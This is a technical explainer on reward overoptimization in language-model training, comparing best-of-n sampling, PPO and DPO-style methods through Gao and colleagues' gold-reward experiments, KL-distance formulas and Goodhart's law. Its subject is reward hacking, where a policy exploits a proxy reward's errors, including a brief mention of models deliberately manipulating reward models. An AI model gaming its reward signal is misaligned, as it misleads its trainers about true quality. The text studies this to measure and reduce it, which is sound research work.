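# How reward overoptimization differs across best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient reinforcement learning and direct preference methods

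## Proxy and gold rewards, and the three methods compared

A large language model answers a prompt by sampling from a probability distribution over possible responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Developers first train the model to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers. After that, they usually optimize it toward responses that people prefer, which requires a measure of quality that a computer can evaluate millions of times. Any such measure contains errors. Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the measured score while true quality falls.

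Three optimization methods are common. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and keeps the one that scores best. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate score. Quality can rise and then fall under all three methods, but the curves differ, as do the ways errors enter.

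### From preference pairs to a proxy reward

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the raw data usually consists of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns such pairs into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

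$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

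A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, fitted to these comparisons. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The labels are noisy, and human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*).

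The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer works on. Measuring how optimization affects true quality requires repeated, independent judgements of the optimized responses, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This gold reward model labels the preference pairs, smaller reward models train on its labels, and the optimizer uses only the smaller models' scores. The experimenters can then compute the gold reward of any response. The gold reward is still a model's output, and the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

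Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The law's usual wording comes from Keith Hoskin in 1996, and the idea from Donald Campbell in 1969 and Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary management. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided it into four types, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Such noise makes gains in gold reward smaller than the proxy suggests but doesn't turn them into losses, so it cannot by itself explain a falling gold reward. The extremal type can explain a fall, because optimization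 carries responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In the causal type, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, and in the adversarial type, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn in their curves mainly to the extremal type and judged their models too weak for adversarial manipulation.

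### Distance from the reference policy

Comparing degrees of optimization takes some measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before optimization:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

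To measure the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy, we sample responses from the optimized policy, calculate how many times likelier each one is than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the optimized policy produced only the best 5% of the reference policy's responses, in the same relative proportions, each would be 20 times likelier and the divergence would be log 20, or 3.0 nats.

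For small changes in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues therefore plot reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, and most later work does the same. However, $d$ measures all movement away from the reference policy, including changes of style that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so policies produced by different methods can have the same $d$ after different amounts of optimization.

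The KL divergence also serves as a brake. The standard objective rewards a high proxy score and charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price per nat. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

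Each response's new probability is its original probability times an exponential of its reward, divided by $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores a unit higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The factor is the same whether the response is truly a unit better or the reward model overrates it by a unit.

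No one can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. PPO with a KL penalty approaches the tilted policy by trial and error, and DPO avoids the sum algebraically. Best-of-n makes no reference to the tilted policy, but it ends up close to it under conditions that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) work out in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*.

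### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ independent responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and $n$ alone controls the amount of optimization. At $n = 1$ the method is equivalent to the reference policy, and increasing $n$ strengthens the selection.

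Gao and colleagues print a sample run on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n = 10$ the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At $n = 100$ the winner was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The reward model would have overrated that sentence at $n = 10$ too, but it wasn't among the ten responses sampled. At $n = 30{,}000$ an answer about potholes won, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Gold reward fluctuates like this on single prompts, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

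Only the order of the scores matters to best-of-n, and that makes its distance from the reference policy easy to work out. Replace each response's score by its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's responses. A single draw has a percentile spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the last expectation equals $-1/n$. Hence

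$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

At large $n$, each further nat of distance takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 samples. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500, about 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts already took roughly 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

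The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide, though many papers treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With $n = 4$, the policy returns the bad output only if all four draws produce it, a chance of 1 in 16. The true KL divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As $n$ grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the policy can do no more than always return the good output.

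If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. In open-ended answers of a paragraph or more, even the most likely text is very improbable, so the error is negligible at ordinary values of $n$. For yes-or-no questions or very short answers, the error can be large, and a best-of-n curve plotted with the formula will then look stretched to the right.

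### Proximal policy optimization

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, before it was applied to language models. In each round of language model training, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A second learned function, the value function, predicts the expected score at each point in a response. The algorithm compares the outcome with this prediction to estimate an advantage $A_t$ for each token, which is positive where the outcome was better than predicted. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, and the updated policy writes the next batch of responses.

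Sampling is costly, so PPO makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. The danger is that repeated passes over the same few responses push the policy much too far. Schulman and colleagues' remedy was clipping. Let $w_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

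With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good token's probability beyond 20% and decreases in a bad token's probability beyond 20%. The minimum makes the correction one-sided, so the full penalty still applies if the policy has moved in the harmful direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which is a limit on how far a single update may move the policy.

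It is easy to take clipping for a safeguard against overoptimization, and it isn't one. It ties each update to the policy of a moment ago, and nothing stops a thousand small steps from adding up to a long journey away from the reference policy. Restraint on the total distance comes from the optional KL penalty. In the form that Coste and colleagues give, the reward for each response becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

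so that at $\beta = 0.1$ a response that has become 20 times likelier loses 0.3 units of reward. Averaged over the policy's samples, the charge equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the loop is then working toward the tilted policy. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their PPO experiments except those that tested the penalty itself.

In PPO, the proxy is again the reward model's score, but the number of training steps and the size of the penalty control the amount of optimization. Scoring responses accurately is also harder in PPO than in best-of-n, because the reward model no longer ranks responses from the unchanged reference policy. It scores responses from the latest policy, and each round of training shifts these toward what scored well in the round before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues,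 2024) describes two prevailing explanations of overoptimization in reinforcement learning. One is that this shift keeps giving the reward model text unlike its training data, and it may score poor responses of that kind highly. The other is that the reward model has learned spurious correlations.

### Direct preference methods

DPO starts from the tilted policy and reads the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

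$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains for a preference pair is a difference of log-ratios, which the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, can supply directly:

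$$\rho_\theta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Replacing the reward difference in the reward model's training loss with $\beta\rho_\theta$ gives the DPO loss, the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)$ over the dataset. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each step raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, with the most weight on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly.

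A small $\beta$ means more optimization, just as a small penalty does in PPO. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, so that $\rho_\theta = \log 4$. At $\beta = 1$, the policy implies that a rater would pick the preferred response 80% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift implies only 53%. If 80% of the labels favor that response, the policy with the smaller $\beta$ has to move much further to fit them.

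The logistic function is one choice of loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several direct methods minimize the average of $g(\beta\rho_\theta)$ and differ in the convex function $g$. Besides DPO, the best-studied of these are identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

| Method | g(z), with z = βρ | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 2 |
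|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(z) | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| IPO (quadratic) | (z − 1)² | −2 | +2 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 |

A negative slope means that training pushes the two responses further apart. All three losses have a negative slope at the start. Once the policy has separated a pair well, at $z = 2$, DPO still pushes the responses apart weakly, SLiC has no effect and IPO pulls them back together. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO for this reason. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that dropping the separate reward model also removes a source of restraint, so DPO can drift toward policies that always give the same response. If every comparison in the data favours one response, DPO's logistic loss has no minimum at any finite gap. It is less clear how much the choice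 of loss matters in practice. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned a range of direct methods under one protocol and found that all performed about as well as DPO or worse.

The hinge loss in the table is a simplified version of the SLiC loss. The original in *SLiC-HF* (2023) applies a hinge with an adjustable margin to the model's log-probabilities, without subtracting the reference policy's. It also adds a cross-entropy term that keeps the model near its fine-tuned starting point.

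In all these direct preference methods, the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, serves as the proxy. The policy and its reward are the same network and change together, whereas in best-of-n and PPO the reward model normally stays fixed during optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues concede that reward hacking is not well defined in this setting, and they look for overoptimization in the quality of the responses instead.

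$\beta$ and the number of training steps both control the amount of optimization, and they partly substitute for each other. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with the logistic loss, the policy soon reached a large KL divergence with $\beta = 0.01$ and stayed near its starting point with $\beta = 100$. Several values of $\beta$ could reach intermediate distances, given the right number of steps.

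However, $\beta$ restrains the policy less tightly than it does in PPO. Tang and colleagues show that a KL penalty acts like a squared penalty on log-ratios for responses that the current policy samples. A direct loss is computed only on responses in its dataset. DPO's derivation guarantees the tilted policy only at the exact minimum of the loss and with data covering every response, and real training meets neither condition. A policy can therefore achieve a low loss on the recorded pairs while shifting probability to responses that appear in none of them.

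### Several coefficients called beta

The letter $\beta$ has two meanings in this literature. In DPO and in PPO's penalty, it is a setting chosen before training, and raising it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Gao and colleagues instead use $\beta$ for a coefficient they estimate after training. In their fitted curves for gold reward against $d$, $\alpha$ is the coefficient for the initial rise and $\beta$ is the coefficient for the term that lowers the reward. A large fitted $\beta$ means that overoptimization starts early. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use $\beta$ in both senses in the same paper, as a training setting and as a fitted coefficient.

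Even values of $\beta$ can't safely be compared across papers, because the conventions differ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar write the tilted policy with $e^{\beta r}$, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of DPO's and a larger value means more optimization. For IPO, Tang and colleagues use a loss that pulls $\beta\rho_\theta$ toward 1, where $\rho_\theta$ is the gap in log-ratios. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets the target at one half, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' version in effect does the same. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO therefore aims for a gap of 10 under the first convention and 5 under the second.

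## Best-of-n and PPO measured against a gold reward model

Researchers had often seen policies exploit reward models, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. They ran best-of-n and PPO against the same proxies to see whether the effect depended on the method. Later studies have reused their experimental design, plot axes and two formulas.

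### How the experiment worked

The setting came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model was the gold model. The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

To make training data, Gao and colleagues had the policy generate two responses to the same prompt and always labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contain none of the disagreement that human annotators show. They had also tried sampling the labels at random, which gave noisier results. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They left out two smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance.

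Gao and colleagues estimated the best-of-$n$ curve from one large batch of responses, using a method that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. The method ranks the responses by proxy reward, takes the top-ranked response in every possible subset of size $n$, and averages their gold rewards. With three responses and $n = 2$, there are three pairs. The top response ranks higher in two of them and the middle response in the third, so the estimate is two-thirds of the top response's gold reward plus one-third of the middle one's. The same batch gives an estimate for every $n$ up to the batch size, so this method needs fewer samples than repeatedly drawing $n$ new responses for each $n$.

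Gao and colleagues tracked the gold reward throughout PPO training. Their main runs used no KL penalty and kept most other settings at their defaults. They warn that different settings might produce different trends.

To make different reward models comparable, the team shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. All the published curves come from this one environment. The team also looked at WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, and reported that the curves looked similar.

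### The two fitted curves

Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two formulas, one for each method, fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both can change with the size and training data of the proxy. Setting the slope of the gold reward curve to zero gives the best stopping point.

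For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold reward is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. (One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For PPO, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero at

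$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At the peak, the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the gain is $\beta$ times the distance. The gold reward returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the distance is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

Some invented coefficients show how different the two shapes are. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for PPO:

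| KL (nats) | d | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | 20 | out of reach | – | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks early and then falls at an accelerating rate, but going far past the peak would take an impractical number of samples, such as 200 billion responses to a prompt. PPO can keep going with more training steps. Its peak is broad, and the peak's position depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, which is 3 in the table. At a ratio of 2.5, for example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak would move from 55 nats to about 20 and the return to zero from 403 nats to about 148.

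Gao and colleagues didn't derive either formula from a theory; they tried various forms on their curves and kept the ones that worked best. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and its prediction agreed with a later experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. That experiment used sixty times as many samples but extended the curve only from $d = 2.4$ to $d = 3.2$ on the horizontal axis. The test of the PPO formula was weaker. They refitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of the runs and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

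The PPO formula must also be wrong near the origin. Its slope grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, so the reward gained per unit of $d$ would be infinite for the first tiny step away from the reference policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a simple argument for a finite slope. The reference policy has never been at an optimum for this reward, so the reward should grow in proportion to a small change in the policy. Since $d$ also grows in proportion to such a change, the reward should rise in proportion to $d$. The PPO formula also behaves oddly below 1 nat, where the logarithm is negative, so a larger $\beta$, which normally indicates a worse proxy, increases the predicted gold reward.

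Gao and colleagues tried to remove the infinite slope by replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which gives a slope of $\alpha$ at the origin, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which adds a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of $\gamma$, at which a power behaves almost like a logarithm. With $\gamma = 1$ the power law is identical to the best-of-n formula, so the two published curves belong to one family. The loss per unit of distance grows in proportion to $d$ for best-of-n and far more slowly for PPO.

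Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the initial rise with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ from a simple model of selection. Rafailov and colleagues applied the PPO formula to direct preference methods. It fitted their win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve.

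### Equal distance and equal proxy reward

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to gain gold reward and to lose it to overoptimization, so at the same KL it had gained less and lost less. In the invented example, best-of-n reaches a gain of 1.2 at 4 nats, and PPO reaches it at about 11. Earlier experiments with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were consistent with this. When a best-of-n policy and a PPO policy had the same average proxy reward, people rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

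Gao and colleagues explain the difference by how each method moves away from the reference policy. Best-of-n searches close to that policy, and its KL divergence from it grows roughly as $\log n$. Each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A steady drift would produce this growth, because if every step pushes in a similar direction, the total change is proportional to the number of steps, and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change. Doubling the length of a PPO run then quadruples the KL, while doubling $n$ adds at most 0.7 nats.

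This explains why PPO moves further from the initial policy, but it doesn't fully explain why PPO gains less per nat. Part of the reason may be that best-of-n reweights responses only by their proxy rank. Two responses with equal scores keep the same relative odds at any $n$, so none of the KL distance comes from features that don't affect the score. PPO adjusts shared network weights, and a change that raises the score can also alter tone or layout, which adds distance without any gain. Gao and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, because a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL distance.

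"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL measures optimization well within one method but is a poor way to compare methods. OpenAI's post "Measuring Goodhart's Law" had made the same point, that "not all nats are equal", and described best-of-n as more efficient per nat at small KL distances but less compute-efficient at large ones. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 samples to reach the same distance.

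The KL values on the best-of-n curve come from the standard formula, which Beirami and colleagues later proved is only an upper bound. When a prompt invites answers as short as "A sponge", a batch of tens of thousands of responses probably contains many duplicates, which would make the true divergence smaller than the plotted one. Correcting this overestimate would move the best-of-n points to the left and make the method look even more efficient per nat, so the overestimate can't explain the gap with PPO.

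When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and PPO give similar curves, and under both methods the gold reward eventually falls. Much of the apparent difference between them therefore comes from how much KL divergence each method needs to reach the same proxy reward. Some differences remain even on this plot. Early in optimization, PPO needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did.

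Reaching PPO's higher peak in gold reward depends on knowing when to stop optimizing, and the proxy reward gives little help because it keeps rising past that peak. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and their fits underestimated the proxy reward at large $d$ under both methods.

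### Reward model size, data and policy size

Overoptimization was less severe with larger proxy reward models. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the PPO fits, a single $\alpha$ worked for all proxy sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. These trends are smooth enough to predict a proxy's peak gold reward from the results for other sizes.

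At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the PPO formula gives a gold reward of exactly $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is the same for every proxy, PPO achieves the same gold reward at 1 nat with a reward model of 3 million parameters as with one a thousand times larger, and the quality of the proxy matters only at larger $d$. The fit is unreliable when $d$ is this small, so this suggests only that the proxies differ little early in training.

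At larger distances, small differences in $\beta$ have large effects. In the invented PPO example, reducing $\beta$ by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.48 to 1.86. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more optimization. But a small error in the estimate of $\beta$ puts the predicted stopping point far from the true one, though it affects the predicted gain less.

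The advantage of large proxies may be partly an artifact of the experimental design. The gold model is a GPT-3 reward model, so it probably shares some of the proxies' mistakes. If both models overrate confident nonsense, the experiment won't register the harm when an optimizer produces it. The 2023 conference version of the paper adds a warning that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Some of the improvement between the smallest and largest proxies could therefore come from increasing resemblance to the gold model, and the experiment cannot separate that from more accurate scoring of quality.

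To test the effect of data size, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fixed the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters for PPO and tried every combination of model size and data size for best-of-n. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but reward models of every size stayed close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. This result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

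To check whether the threshold reflected too few training steps instead of too little data, Gao and colleagues trained on the same comparisons repeatedly. A reward model that assigns both responses equal probability has a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward after optimization either, so improving the proxies required new comparisons.

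The fitted coefficients varied less regularly with data size than with model size, and Aouad and colleagues investigated the relationship with data size four years later. Gao and colleagues also suspected that a reward model's robustness might depend only on its validation loss, so that a small model trained on plenty of data and a large one trained on less would be equally robust if their losses were equal. The gold rewards at $n = 1{,}000$ weakly supported this hypothesis. If it is right, a developer could roughly estimate a proxy's robustness from its validation loss before optimizing against it.

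Policy size had less effect than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, even though a stronger optimizer might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold rewards, which measures how much of the apparent gain is illusory, was also almost the same for both policies. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

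Gao and colleagues tentatively explain this by treating KL-penalized reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference with the reference policy as its prior. A larger policy might then model human demonstrations better without putting more optimization pressure on the proxy. The finding rests on only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about much more capable models. They also caution that the curves may stop holding once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

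### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several sizes of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. With larger penalties, the KL divergence stopped growing and the gold reward leveled off earlier in training. But the gold rewards from all the runs fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, so stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence would have given the same gold reward as using a penalty.

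At the same KL divergence, PPO runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards than runs without one, but no more gold reward. The extra proxy reward was all error, so the penalty was set to zero in the other experiments.

A reader of Gao and colleagues' online post about the paper pointed out that a penalized run and an early-stopped run can reach the same distance and gold reward but still produce different policies, since their proxy rewards differ. The reader also argued that the equivalence should stop holding as the proxy improves. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a penalty that raised the proxy reward at a given distance would have to raise the gold reward too. The reply suggested that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same distance and that the extra steps may exploit the proxy further. Nobody had measured how much the two kinds of policy differed.

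The paper reports this result with less confidence than its others, because it recurred in other environments but disappeared with other PPO settings. It does fit with practice elsewhere at the time. The experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a penalty of only 0.001 per nat, which took less than 0.1 off the reward at typical distances, and that paper's discussion suggests the penalty may have been unnecessary.

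PPO's clipping only keeps each update close to a recent policy, but this also slows the drift away from the reference policy. In these experiments, this indirect restraint appeared to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues didn't know why. Their results aren't a general reason to drop the penalty, but they undermine the assumption that a penalized policy is more trustworthy than an unpenalized one at the same distance from the reference policy.

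### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues connect the terms of their formulas to types of Goodhart's law. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and regressional noise alone would only reduce the gold reward's slope. They therefore read the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and the $\beta$ term mostly as extremal Goodhart. On this reading, the decrease in $\beta$ as reward models get larger measures their improving robustness.

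This is a reasonable way to describe the best-of-n curve. For PPO, the split between the two terms is partly arbitrary because it depends on the unit of distance. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies every distance by a constant. This shifts the logarithm of the distance by a constant, which moves part of the $\beta$ term into $\alpha$. The curve stays the same, but its supposed regressional and extremal parts change. The terms don't mix this way in the best-of-n formula, because one is linear in distance and the other quadratic, whatever the unit.

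Another reader of the post objected more generally that there was no reason for Goodhart effects to separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that at least some regressional error, the kind that resembles well-behaved independent noise, can be cleanly separated. They agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". Causal Goodhart, for instance, would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments, because both raise the proxy reward without changing the gold reward.

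*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) attributes the decline in gold reward to dependence between the reward model's errors and true quality, meaning that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. This explanation is compatible with the extremal reading, but it requires only that the features that earn undeserved reward also lower true quality, not that the responses be unusual in general.

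### Repeated rounds of feedback

If the extremal reading is right, and the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, then collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses should help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a repeated cycle in which people compare responses from the latest policies and the developers then train a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together.

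Gao and colleagues used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances $d$ of successive rounds add up. The second assumption is plausible because KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to it. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, each one contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

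$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the invented PPO example, a single round reaches its peak gain of 1.48 at $d = 7.4$. Four rounds over the same distance would add about 2.05, more than doubling the gain. The losses associated with $\alpha$ do not change, so the paper interprets new data as reducing extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

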